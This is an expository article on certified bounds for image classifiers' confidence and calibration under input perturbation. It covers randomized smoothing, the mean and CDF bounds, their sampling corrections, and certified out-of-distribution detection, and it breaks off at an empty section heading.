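# Certified bounds on a classifier's confidence and calibration under input perturbation

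## Confidence, calibration and what a certificate proves

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. Most modern classifiers also give each answer a confidence, a number between 0 and 1 that users tend to read as the chance that the answer is right. A small deliberate change to the input can change this number, sometimes without changing the answer. A certified bound on confidence is a proof that the number stays within stated limits as long as the change to the input stays below a stated size. Researchers first derived such bounds for single predictions around 2020 and later used them to bound calibration, the agreement between confidence and accuracy over a whole dataset.

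The bounds matter because people act on confidences. In *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) describe a lender that uses a classifier to predict which customers will default and sets loan prices based on the classifier's confidence. If the confidences differ from the real default rates, the lender either underestimates its risk or quotes uncompetitive prices. This can happen without any predicted label changing, and attackers can cause it deliberately.

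### Confidence and calibration

A neural network classifier maps an input x to a score vector f(x) of K non-negative numbers that sum to 1, one for each class. The last step of the network, the softmax, computes these scores by exponentiating each raw output and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The predicted label is the class with the highest score, and the confidence is that score. If the scores are 0.70 for cat, 0.20 for dog and 0.10 for fox, the label is "cat" and the confidence is 0.70.

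A softmax output of 0.70 does not guarantee a 70% chance that the prediction is correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines a calibrated classifier as one whose confidence matches how often it is correct, at every confidence level. For example, about 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be correct. The paper found that a 110-layer image network was, on average, much more confident than it was accurate. That finding does not hold for all newer networks. *VOLTA* (2026), a paper on training calibrated networks, cites a 2021 comparison in which Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixers were both highly accurate and well calibrated.

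With finite data nobody can check the definition directly, since hardly any two predictions share exactly the same confidence. The usual way round this is to sort the predictions into M bins by confidence and compare averages within each bin. The result is the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here N is the number of predictions, |Bₘ| is the number in bin m, acc(Bₘ) is the share of predictions in the bin that are correct, and conf(Bₘ) is the bin's mean confidence. A second measure, the top-label Brier score, is computed without bins as the mean of (c − z)², where z is the confidence and c is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one.

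Take five predictions and bins of width 0.2:

| Confidence | Correct? | Bin | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.0025 |
| 0.90 | yes | 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.0100 |
| 0.85 | no | 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.7225 |
| 0.75 | yes | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.0625 |
| 0.65 | yes | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.1225 |

The upper bin has a mean confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 2/3, so its gap of 0.233, weighted by 3/5, adds 0.14 to the ECE. The lower bin has a mean confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of 1, so its gap of 0.30, weighted by 2/5, adds 0.12. The ECE is therefore 0.26. The squared errors sum to 0.92, which gives a Brier score of 0.184, and most of it comes from the single confident mistake.

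The ECE depends on the choice of bins. With one bin for all five predictions, the mean confidence (0.82) nearly equals the accuracy (0.80) and the ECE drops to 0.02, because overconfidence in one group cancels underconfidence in the other. The estimate also jumps when a confidence crosses a bin edge, which makes it harder to prove results about it.

Accuracy and calibration are separate properties, so a guarantee on accuracy alone does not protect calibration. Emde and colleagues show the separation with a simple construction. Suppose a classifier gives confidence 0.5 every time and is always right. All its predictions fall in one bin with accuracy 1, so the ECE is |1 − 0.5| = 0.5. If the true labels are swapped so that the same classifier is always wrong, the accuracy drops to 0 but the ECE is |0 − 0.5|, which is still 0.5. If the classifier is instead kept always right and its confidence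 is raised to 1, the ECE falls to 0 with no change in accuracy. The Brier score reflects both properties, since a classifier has to be both right and confident to score well, but it is also the same in the first two cases, at 0.25.

### Attacks and certificates

An image x is a list of numbers, and a perturbation δ is a list of the same length added to it. The most common measure of a perturbation's size in this literature is the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. All perturbed inputs x + δ with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ R form a ball of radius R around x. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that a perturbation of ℓ2 norm 1.0, with pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, could change one pixel by the full 255 brightness levels, 100 pixels by 25 levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8.

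One way to test a classifier is to attack it by searching the ball for a perturbation that changes its answer. If the search finds one, the classifier is not robust at that input. Such a perturbation may still exist when the search fails, and the history of the field gives little reason to trust failed attacks as evidence of robustness.

The defence "ensemble everything everywhere" combines a network's internal signals from noisy copies of the image at several resolutions. Under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, it kept 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and 48% on CIFAR-100 (the same with a hundred classes). In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) reduced these figures to 11% and 14% under the same perturbation limit. The defence's randomness and its way of combining signals had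 hidden the direction in which an attack should move. The researchers therefore attacked a simplified copy, averaging over many random runs, and used the resulting images against the original.

They also ran a revealing check on the original test. They rebuilt the classifier's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial neighbour, and the original attack code passed this test only 60% of the time. (Attacks can err in the other direction too: a bug in the first version of their own report had let the perturbations grow past the permitted size.)

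A certificate is a proof that covers every point in the ball, including those that no attack has tried. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) distinguish certificates from accuracy measured under attack by what would refute each. A single counterexample inside its radius refutes a certificate for a specific input, but one more adversarial example does not contradict a reported accuracy of 60% under attack, which already allows for failures.

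Most certification methods that work on large networks may fail to certify an input even when no harmful perturbation exists. The most damage an adversary can do therefore lies between the lower limit given by attacks and the upper limit given by certificates.

### Gaussian smoothing and the certified radius

Some methods compute certificates by tracking a perturbation's effect through the network layer by layer. Their guarantees are deterministic, but they have long scaled poorly to large models. *LipNeXt* (2026) does extend one deterministic approach to networks with billions of parameters. Most work on certified confidence instead uses Gaussian smoothing (also called randomized smoothing), which works with any network.

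A smoothed classifier uses an ordinary network, called the base classifier, to label many noisy copies of the input, and returns the most common label. The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ, and is drawn independently for every pixel of each copy. The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the base classifier.

It works because a small shift of the input moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly. The old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the vote cannot change much. Cohen and colleagues turned this into an exact radius:

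R = σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(p1) − Φ⁻¹(p2))

Here σ is the noise level, p1 is the probability that the base classifier gives a noisy copy the most common label, and p2 is the same probability for the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so a standard normal variable falls below Φ⁻¹(p) with probability p. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. No perturbation with ℓ2 norm below R changes the smoothed label.

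With σ = 0.5, p1 = 0.90 and p2 = 0.05, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.64) ≈ 0.73. If the runner-up has all of the remaining 10%, the formula simplifies to σ·Φ⁻¹(p1), which gives 0.64.

The proof assumes the worst base classifier that fits the observed votes. With two classes, this classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the perturbation. If the input moves a distance r towards that boundary, the top label's share of the vote falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p1) − r/σ). In the example with p1 = 0.90, the share is still about 78% at r = 0.25 and reaches 50%, a tie, at r = 0.64. Since such a classifier is possible, nobody can prove a larger radius from the vote probabilities alone. A real network rarely has this worst-case boundary, so its true safe distance is often longer.

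### Sampling and the failure probability

Nobody can compute p1 exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They first draw 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the top label, then 100,000 fresh ones to count how often the classifier predicts that label. From the count they calculate a lower confidence limit, which the true p1 exceeds with probability at least 1 − α. They assign the remaining probability to the runner-up and report R = σ·Φ⁻¹(lower limit). If the lower limit is not above one half, the procedure abstains.

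If 9,000 of 10,000 copies agree and α = 0.001, the usual setting, the lower limit is about 0.89 instead of the observed 0.90. With σ = 0.5, this reduces the radius from 0.64 to 0.61.

The failure probability α is the chance that an unlucky sample leads the procedure to certify a radius that is too large. It applies to each input separately, so a run over 10,000 images at α = 0.001 could be expected to include up to ten false certificates. *LipNeXt* calls this disqualifying for security-critical uses and adds that a smaller α takes significantly more samples. The claim about samples seems overstated to me, because when all the votes agree, lowering α from 0.001 to 0.000001 only doubles the number needed for the same radius. Cohen and colleagues likewise found that their results barely depended on α.

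The baseline cost is a fairer target. *RRISE* (2026) puts it at over 1,500 GPU-hours for the 50,000 ImageNet images, at 100,000 samples each. (ImageNet is a standard collection of full-size photographs in 1,000 classes.)

Sampling also caps the radius. Even if all n copies agree, the lower limit for p1 is only α^(1/n). At α = 0.001, the largest possible radius is about 3.2σ with 10,000 samples and 3.8σ with 100,000, so taking ten times as many samples adds only about 0.6σ.

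### Certified accuracy

A certificate shows only that a label stays constant, so the label may still be wrong. The standard summary is therefore certified accuracy at radius R, the share of test inputs that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least R. Cohen and colleagues reached 49% on ImageNet at radius 0.5. Later systems clean each noisy copy with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, before classifying it. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) reports 74% at the same radius with this approach. That figure comes from only 100 test images, so it could easily be off by several points.

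Increasing the noise level σ makes it possible to certify larger radii but makes the images harder to recognise. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports results for one ImageNet classifier at two noise levels. With σ = 0.5, its certified accuracy is 64.4% at radius 0.5, 34.8% at radius 1.5 and zero at radius 2.0. With σ = 1.0, the figures at the same radii are 47.8%, 29.4% and 24.0%. The accuracy of zero arises because certification used 10,000 samples, which limits the radius to 3.2σ, or 1.6 when σ = 0.5.

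### Averaging votes and averaging scores

The smoothed classifier described so far returns a label but no confidence score. The vote share p1 measures how often the base classifier picks a label under noise, not how confident it is each time. Each noisy copy contributes one vote to its top class, so a copy that scores 51% for "cat" counts the same as one that scores 99%, as Kumar, Levine and colleagues observe in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (2020).

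Their example is a two-class problem in which 95% of the copies agree on the label. The winning score on every copy is 0.51 in one case and 0.99 in the other. Both cases have the same votes and therefore the same certified radius, about 0.82 at σ = 0.5. Averaging the scores instead of the votes gives 0.95 × 0.51 + 0.05 × 0.49 ≈ 0.51 in the first case and 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.94 in the second. The label radius is therefore the same for a classifier that is close to guessing as for one that is nearly certain.

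Kumar and colleagues therefore define the smoothed score vector as the average of f(x + noise) over the noise, and take its largest entry as the confidence. Averaging the scores can give a different label from counting votes. With two classes, if the classifier gives "cat" a score of 0.51 on 60% of the noisy copies and 0.01 on the other 40%, "cat" wins the vote, but its average score is only 0.31, so the other class has the higher average. Emde and colleagues later take the label from the votes and the confidence from the averaged scores, which makes sense only when both methods pick the same class.

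The certified radius of Cohen and colleagues guarantees only that the predicted label stays the same. An averaged confidence score of 0.94 can still fall a long way within that radius, and limiting the fall requires a separate bound on the averaged score.

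## Bounding the confidence of one prediction, 2019–2020

The earliest bound on an averaged score came from privacy research. A computation on a database of personal records is differentially private if it adds enough randomness that changing one record barely alters the distribution of the results. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, treated an image as the database and its pixels as the records. The noise that would hide one person's data then hides a small perturbation to the image.

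In symbols, a randomized computation A meets the standard with parameters ε and κ if, for any set S of results and any two inputs x and x′ within a stated distance of each other,

P(A(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(A(x′) ∈ S) + κ

Let A(x) be the score that a network gives one class on a noisy copy of x. The average score at x, written p, is the integral of P(A(x) > t) over t from 0 to 1. Integrating the inequality P(A(x) > t) ≤ e^ε·P(A(x′) > t) + κ over the same range gives p ≤ e^ε·p′ + κ, where p′ is the average score at x′. A perturbation therefore cannot push the average below (p − κ)/e^ε. If the noise added to the pixels is Gaussian with standard deviation σ = √(2 ln(1.25/κ)) · R/ε, and ε is at most 1, the bound holds for perturbations of size up to R.

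Lecuyer and colleagues used this to certify a label when the lower limit on its average score exceeds the upper limit for every other class. They reported about 60% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.1. Other certified defences at the time could not handle networks as large as theirs.

The inequality gives a weak bound on confidence. For an average score of 0.9 and a perturbation of size σ/4, the best choice of κ gives a lower limit of 0.46. Applying the inequality to one minus the score, which also lies between 0 and 1, raises the limit to 0.77. The best provable limit, derived below, is 0.85. For a perturbation of size σ, the condition ε ≤ 1 requires κ to be above 0.75, so the inequality guarantees almost nothing.

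### The slope of an averaged score

In early 2019, Cohen and colleagues replaced the privacy argument with an exact one, but only for votes. A few months later, *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) extended the exact argument to averaged scores. The paper is mainly about a training method that attacks the averaged score. The extension is in an appendix, as two lemmas about any function f with values between 0 and 1, such as the score for one class, and its average p(x) under Gaussian noise.

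By the first lemma, p changes by at most √(2/π)/σ, or about 0.80/σ, per unit of distance. Under this bound, a perturbation of size σ could lower a score of 0.9 to 0.10. The proof uses only the fact that f lies between −1 and 1. Since scores are never negative, the constant can be halved to 0.40/σ, which raises the lowest possible score from 0.10 to 0.50.

Under the second, stronger lemma, Φ⁻¹(p(x)) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. Φ⁻¹ stretches the scale near 0 and 1, so a fixed step in Φ⁻¹(p) is a large step in p near 0.5 and a small one near 0 or 1. The slope of p is at most 0.40/σ at p = 0.5, 0.18/σ at p = 0.9 and 0.03/σ at p = 0.99, so very high confidence can fall only slowly at first as the input is perturbed.

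The proof takes σ = 1 and a direction u of length 1. The slope of p in that direction is the average of f(x + X)·(X·u), where X is the noise and X·u is its component along u. For a fixed average p, the slope is largest when f is 1 wherever X·u is above a cut-off and 0 everywhere else, with the cut-off chosen so that f averages p. For any other f, moving some of the score from points with a smaller X·u to points with a larger one would raise the slope without changing the average. The largest slope is φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), where φ is the standard normal density. The slope of Φ⁻¹ at p is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), so by the chain rule the slope of Φ⁻¹(p) in the direction u is at most 1.

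This argument does not depend on the network. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks with built-in limits on their slope, points out that f only has to be measurable (have a well-defined average) and that the constant 1/σ depends only on the noise level.

### The mean bound

Over a distance R, Φ⁻¹(p) can fall or rise by at most R/σ. Converting back to scores gives the mean bound:

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ) ≤ score after the perturbation ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + R/σ)

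If the mean score is 0.9 and R = σ, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28, so the lower limit is Φ(0.28) ≈ 0.61 and the upper limit is Φ(2.28) ≈ 0.99. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) calls this kind of guarantee a soft certificate, as opposed to a binary certificate, which covers only the label.

Kumar and colleagues state the mean bound as their first theorem and derive it from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the best way to tell two probability distributions apart. This proof is slightly longer than the slope argument, but it identifies the worst-case classifier.

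Let g be the density of the noisy copies around x, and g′ their density around the perturbed input x + δ. The ratio g′(z)/g(z) depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ, and it grows in that direction. Among all functions f that average p around x, the one with the lowest average around x + δ therefore puts its high scores where the ratio is smallest, farthest in the direction opposite δ. This worst f is 1 on a half-space S, whose boundary is perpendicular to δ, and 0 beyond it. For S to have probability p around x, the boundary must lie σ·Φ⁻¹(p) ahead of x in the direction of δ. The boundary is then σ·Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖ ahead of x + δ, so the probability of S around x + δ is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

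It remains to check that no other f does worse. Let t be the value of g′/g on the boundary. The average of f around x + δ, minus the probability of S there, equals

∫ f·g′ (outside S) − ∫ (1 − f)·g′ (inside S)

g′ is at least t·g outside S and at most t·g inside it, so replacing g′ by t·g in both integrals cannot increase the expression. The result is t times the same difference measured around x, which is zero because f and S both average p there. The upper limit follows in the same way, with the half-space on the other side.

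The formula is the same as for vote shares, with the average score in place of the share of votes. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) makes the general point that smoothing certifies the expectation of any bounded function, whether its values are votes or scores. The worst case is a function that jumps from 1 to 0. Such a function at least has the right type of values for votes, since each noisy copy contributes 0 or 1, but it looks nothing like a network that scores 0.8 on one copy and 0.95 on the next.

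### The flat classifier and the CDF bound

Kumar and colleagues give an extreme example of how much the mean bound loses by using only the average score. Suppose the base classifier gives the top class a score of 0.55 on every noisy copy of the input. Because Gaussian noise can reach every region of space, the score must be 0.55 almost everywhere, so no perturbation of any size can change its average. The mean bound must also hold for the worst classifier with the same average, which scores 1 on 55% of the copies and 0 on the other 45%. It therefore guarantees a score above one half only up to a radius of 0.13σ.

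Their remedy is to use the whole distribution of scores under noise, which the samples reveal at no extra cost. The result is the CDF bound, named after the cumulative distribution function, which gives the probability that a random quantity falls below each possible value. Choose score levels 0 < s₁ < s₂ < … < sₙ < 1, and set s₀ = 0 and sₙ₊₁ = 1. Let pⱼ be the probability that a noisy copy scores at least sⱼ. Then, for every perturbation of size at most R, the average score is at least

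Σⱼ (sⱼ − sⱼ₋₁) · Φ(Φ⁻¹(pⱼ) − R/σ)

and at most

s₁ + Σⱼ (sⱼ₊₁ − sⱼ) · Φ(Φ⁻¹(pⱼ) + R/σ)

with j running from 1 to n in both sums.

The proof of the lower limit starts by rounding every score down to the nearest level. A copy that scores between s₂ and s₃ then counts as s₂, which is the sum of the steps s₁ − 0 and s₂ − s₁. A copy's rounded score includes the step sⱼ − sⱼ₋₁ only if its original score is at least sⱼ, so the average rounded score is the sum of the steps, each multiplied by the probability of reaching its level. Because a copy either reaches a level or doesn't, the Neyman–Pearson argument applies as it does to a vote. A perturbation of size R can reduce the probability of reaching sⱼ from pⱼ to no less than Φ(Φ⁻¹(pⱼ) − R/σ). Adding up the steps, each multiplied by its reduced probability, gives the lower limit. The proof of the upper limit rounds scores up and lets each probability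 rise.

(The privacy proof also worked level by level, but its inequality has the same two constants at every level, so the sum collapses back into a statement about the mean.)

Treating the levels separately does not loosen the bound, because a single classifier is the worst case at every level. It is built by stacking the half-spaces for the different levels, which have parallel boundaries and lie one inside another. Its score descends in steps along the direction of the perturbation, and the width of each step matches the observed distribution. The bound is therefore tight, meaning that no better limit follows from the probabilities pⱼ alone.

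Take a classifier with the same mean of 0.9 as before, but suppose that half of the noisy copies score 0.8 and the other half score almost 1. For the lower limit, use a level at 0.8, which every copy reaches, and one just below 1, which half of them reach. At R = σ,

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × Φ(0 − 1) = 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.159 ≈ 0.83

For the upper limit, use one level just above 0.8, which half of the copies reach:

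0.8 + 0.2 × Φ(0 + 1) = 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.841 ≈ 0.97

The perturbation can shift copies from the upper step to the lower one, but no further, because 0.8 is the lowest step. The exact bounds at other radii follow.

| Radius R | Mean bound | CDF bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25σ | 0.849 to 0.937 | 0.880 to 0.920 |
| 0.5σ | 0.783 to 0.963 | 0.862 to 0.938 |
| σ | 0.611 to 0.989 | 0.832 to 0.968 |
| 2σ | 0.236 to 0.999 | 0.805 to 0.995 |

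Emde and colleagues omit the leading s₁ from the upper limit when they restate the theorem, presumably by mistake. Without it, the upper limit at R = σ would be 0.17 for a classifier whose unperturbed confidence is 0.9.

The two bounds differ most for a hesitant classifier. In the earlier two-class example, 95% of the copies agree on the label, σ is 0.5 and the certified label radius is 0.82. If the winning score is always 0.51, the average is about 0.51, and the mean bound allows it to fall to 0.05 within that radius. The CDF bound keeps it from falling below 0.50, because no copy scores below 0.49. If the winning score is always 0.99, the average is 0.94, and the mean bound allows it to fall to 0.47, while the CDF bound again gives 0.50. Even the tighter CDF bound therefore allows a confident prediction to lose nearly half its confidence without changing its label.

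In *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024) reuse both bounds for sets of labels instead of single labels. They describe each bound as the solution to the same optimization problem, a search for the score function that a perturbation moves furthest. The mean bound allows every function with the right average, while the CDF bound allows only those that also have the right distribution. With exact probabilities and enough levels, the CDF bound is therefore never looser than the mean bound. The two are equal when every score is 0 or 1, because the mean then determines the whole distribution.

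*Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (2022) certifies averaged softmax scores from their mean and a measure of their spread, and estimates both with the distribution-based intervals that Kumar and colleagues introduced.

### The price of sampling

In practice the probabilities pⱼ come from a finite number m of noisy copies. Kumar and colleagues allow for this with the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. With probability at least 1 − α, the observed share of copies above a level differs from the true probability by at most

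w = √(ln(2/α) / (2m))

and this holds for all levels at once. They can therefore choose the levels after seeing the scores, and they space them so that each interval between levels contains the same number of samples. For the lower limit they subtract w from every observed share, and for the upper limit they add it. With 100,000 samples and α = 0.001, w is about 0.006.

This small correction lowers the lower limit in the example from 0.83 to 0.78. The observed share of copies scoring at least 0.8 is 100%, and the correction reduces it to 99.4%. The inequality allows the remaining 0.6% to score zero, and a perturbation of size σ could raise their share to 6.6%. With 10,000 samples the limit drops further, to 0.71. The upper limit rises only from 0.968 to 0.969 with 100,000 samples, because a copy that scores higher than observed can gain at most 0.2.

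With 100,000 samples, the flat classifier's radius also shrinks, from infinity to 1.17σ, beyond which the guaranteed score is no longer above one half. This is still about ten times the 0.11σ that the mean bound gives after its own correction.

Much of this loss comes from the choice of inequality. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz correction has the same width at every level, although a share close to 0% or 100% is much easier to estimate than one near 50%. Fixing the example's two levels before sampling and computing a separate binomial limit for each, as Cohen and colleagues do for votes, raises the lower limit back to about 0.83, even with α split between the two levels.

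The mean bound also has a sampling correction. Kumar and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for the average of any quantity between 0 and 1. The correction subtracts √(ln(1/α)/(2m)), or 0.0059 with the usual settings, and reduces the lower limit in the example from 0.61 to 0.60. *It's Simplex! Disaggregating Measures to Improve Certified Robustness* (2023) explains that averaged softmax scores need a general inequality such as Hoeffding's, whereas vote counts allow a limit based on the Beta distribution. At an observed share of 0.9, the limit for votes is about twice as close to the observed value as Hoeffding's limit.

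Averages can make up for this disadvantage when the scores vary little. *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing* (2023) replaces Hoeffding's inequality with Bernstein's, whose correction shrinks with the variance, and limits the network's slope so that its scores vary less under noise. In the running example, the scores lie 0.1 from their mean, and a Bernstein correction would be about 0.0014, a quarter of Hoeffding's. This would tighten the estimate of the mean but not the worst-case calculation that uses it, so the lower limit would still be about 0.61.

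The other drawback is computing time. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, shows that the customary 100,000 runs of the network per input are not always necessary. A procedure that checks only whether a label is safe at one fixed radius can stop as soon as it has enough evidence, with the same statistical guarantee. His procedures are for votes. A confidence interval has no such natural stopping point, since more samples always narrow it a little further.

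### From a threshold to a radius

The bounds limit how far the confidence can fall within a given radius. Someone who acts only on predictions with confidence above 0.85 needs the reverse, the largest radius within which the confidence provably stays above 0.85. The sum in the CDF bound has no simple inverse, but it falls steadily as R grows, so Kumar and colleagues find the radius by binary search. They evaluate the bound at the middle of an interval, keep the half that contains the crossing point, and repeat. Each round halves the error, so about a dozen rounds locate the radius to within a thousandth of the starting interval. The search doesn't require running the network again, because the scores from the original samples can be reused for every R.

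In the example with half the scores at 0.8 and half near 1, the exact radius for a threshold of 0.85 is 0.67σ. With 100,000 samples, the radius falls to 0.43σ. The mean bound, with its Hoeffding correction, gives 0.21σ.

### Average score and margin

Kumar and colleagues use the same method to bound two measures of confidence, the average softmax score used so far and the average margin. The margin on a noisy copy is the score of the chosen class minus the highest score among the other classes. Margins range from −1 to 1, and the bounds apply to them after rescaling.

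The average margin is better than the average score for proving that the label is safe. Since the scores sum to 1, an average score guarantees the label only if it stays above one half. A classifier that gives 0.45 to "cat", 0.30 to "dog" and 0.25 to "fox" on every copy fails this test, although "cat" always wins. Its average margin is 0.15, which is enough, because any class with a positive average margin has the highest average score. The margin on a copy is at least twice the score minus 1, so the average margin is positive whenever the average score is above one half.

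The margin can still fail to certify labels that are safe. Suppose "cat" scores 0.4 on every copy, while "dog" scores 0.6 on half of the copies and 0 on the rest, and "fox" does the opposite. The averages are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, so "cat" is the prediction. Its average margin is −0.2, because another class scores 0.2 higher on every copy.

An upper bound on the original class's score is an upper bound on the confidence only while that class remains the prediction, so it must be paired with a label certificate. In the same example, the CDF bound correctly fixes the score for "cat" at 0.4 under any perturbation, but a perturbation of size σ could raise the average for "dog" to 0.6 × Φ(1) ≈ 0.50. The prediction would then be "dog", with a confidence of 0.50. A lower bound on the original class's score is always a lower bound on the confidence, because the confidence is the highest score.

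The average score is the relevant measure for calibration. A margin of 0.6 does not mean a 60% chance of being right, so it cannot be compared with accuracy.

### Experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Kumar and colleagues tested the bounds on residual networks that Cohen and colleagues had trained with Gaussian noise, with 110 layers for CIFAR-10 and 50 for ImageNet. They drew 100,000 noisy copies of each image, set α to 0.001, and used the same noise level that each network was trained with, which was 0.25 in the main experiments and 0.50 in the appendix.

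Before comparing bounds, they checked whether confidence needed a separate certificate. If a large label radius always went with a high score, the radius could be used as a measure of confidence. They plotted radius against score at σ = 0.25 and found very little correlation. Some CIFAR-10 images had high scores and small radii, and many ImageNet images had low scores and large radii. They also compared low-radius images with high scores to high-radius images with low scores and found no pronounced visual difference between the two groups.

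The ImageNet plot has one artefact: sampling caps the radius at about 0.95 at this noise level, and many images are at that limit. Some of them would have had larger radii with more samples, so the plot probably understates any relation between score and radius among the most stable images. The cap does not explain the low scores of some images at the limit. The network gave nearly every noisy copy of those images the same label but had little confidence in it.

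The main experiment measured certified accuracy while also requiring the confidence to stay provably above a given threshold. It compared the CDF bound with the mean bound at each threshold. The CDF bound certified significantly more images than the mean bound on both datasets, for instance at radius 0.25. With the margin threshold set at zero, certified accuracy was slightly higher than with the average score, as expected from the relation between the two measures.

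An extra experiment on CIFAR-10 tested whether the mean bound does poorly because of Hoeffding's inequality rather than the loss of information. The researchers computed the mean bound from the raw sample average with no correction, an advantage no valid procedure could give it, and kept the full correction on the CDF bound. The mean bound still mostly stayed below the CDF bound. The same happens in the running example, where the uncorrected mean bound is 0.61 and the corrected CDF bound is 0.78. The CDF bound can lose its advantage when nearly all scores are close to 0 or 1, because the distribution then adds little to the mean and the CDF bound still needs a sampling correction.

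These experiments all concern lower limits, because the aim was to keep confidence above a threshold. Calibration also needs upper limits, because a wrong prediction harms calibration more when it is more confident. Emde and colleagues later measured the distance between the upper and lower limits. They took 500 random images from the CIFAR-10 test set, again with the networks of Cohen and colleagues, and computed the Hoeffding and CDF intervals over a range of noise levels and radii. The CDF interval was narrower throughout, but this may not hold for other networks or sample sizes. For a network whose scores under noise are all 0 or 1, the CDF interval would be slightly wider, because its correction is 0.0062 and Hoeffding's is 0.0059.

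Neither bound shows whether the confidence is justified. Kumar and colleagues write in their closing section that their method gives no guarantee about the calibration of the underlying network, and that certificates always carry a risk of "conveying a false sense of confidence". For example, the flat classifier gives "cat" a score of 0.55 on every CIFAR-10 image, so no perturbation can change its confidence. But only one in ten of the test images is a cat, so it is right 10% of the time and its calibration error is 0.45.

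## Upper bounds on confidence for unfamiliar inputs, 2020–2021

None of CIFAR-10's ten classes is an ape, so any label a CIFAR-10 classifier gives to a photograph of a chimpanzee is wrong. The least harmful output is a score of 0.1 for every class. The useful certificate is therefore an upper bound on confidence, which proves that no small change to the photograph can make the classifier confident. A lower bound doesn't help, because a drop in confidence does no harm here.

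Unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution, inputs come from outside the population that supplied the training data. A simple way to detect them is to accept a prediction only if its confidence is above a threshold. Outlier exposure, a common training method, improves this detection by adding a large collection of unrelated images to the training data and rewarding the classifier for giving all classes equal scores on them.

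Adversarial perturbations can undo the low confidence that outlier exposure produces on unfamiliar inputs. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) shows a chimpanzee photograph on which a network trained with outlier exposure has low confidence. A change of at most 0.01 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, makes the network overconfident. The paper's training method, GOOD (Guaranteed Out-Of-distribution Detection), produced a network whose confidence provably stays below 0.227 under every such change to the photograph.

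The usual measure of detection is the AUC, the probability that a random familiar image gets a higher confidence than a random unfamiliar one. Perfect separation gives 100% and random scores give 50%. The guaranteed AUC replaces each unfamiliar image's confidence with its certified upper bound, while the adversarial AUC replaces it with the highest confidence that an attack could find. The worst-case AUC lies between the two. Both leave the familiar images unperturbed, so neither covers attacks on them.

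### Interval bound propagation

A limit of ε on the change to each pixel is a limit on the perturbation's ℓ∞ norm, its largest single entry. Every pixel then lies in its own interval, from x − ε to x + ε. Interval bound propagation computes a matching interval for every neuron, one layer at a time. The upper limit of a weighted sum uses the upper limits of inputs with positive weights and the lower limits of inputs with negative weights. The lower limit does the reverse:

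upper′ = a(W⁺·upper + W⁻·lower + b)

lower′ = a(W⁺·lower + W⁻·upper + b)

Here W⁺ and W⁻ hold the layer's positive and negative weights, b holds its constants, and a is the activation function. Bitterwolf and colleagues use the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. It never reverses the order of two numbers, so applying it to both limits keeps them valid. (Their printed formula for the lower limit has a misprint, corrected here.)

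Suppose two pixels have the values 0.5 and 0.3, and each can change by up to ε = 0.1. A neuron that computes 2x₁ − x₂ lies between 2 × 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.4 and 2 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 1.0. A second neuron, which computes 2x₁ + x₂, lies between 1.0 and 1.6. These limits are exact. If the next layer subtracts the first neuron from the second, the result is 2x₂, which lies between 0.4 and 0.8. The interval method gives 0 to 1.2, a range three times as wide, because it doesn't account for both neurons depending on the same pixels.

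*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) describes how such errors accumulate from layer to layer. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore use fairly shallow networks, with five convolutional layers and two or three fully connected ones. According to *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022), the calculation takes only as much compute as four ordinary runs of the network.

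### The cap on confidence

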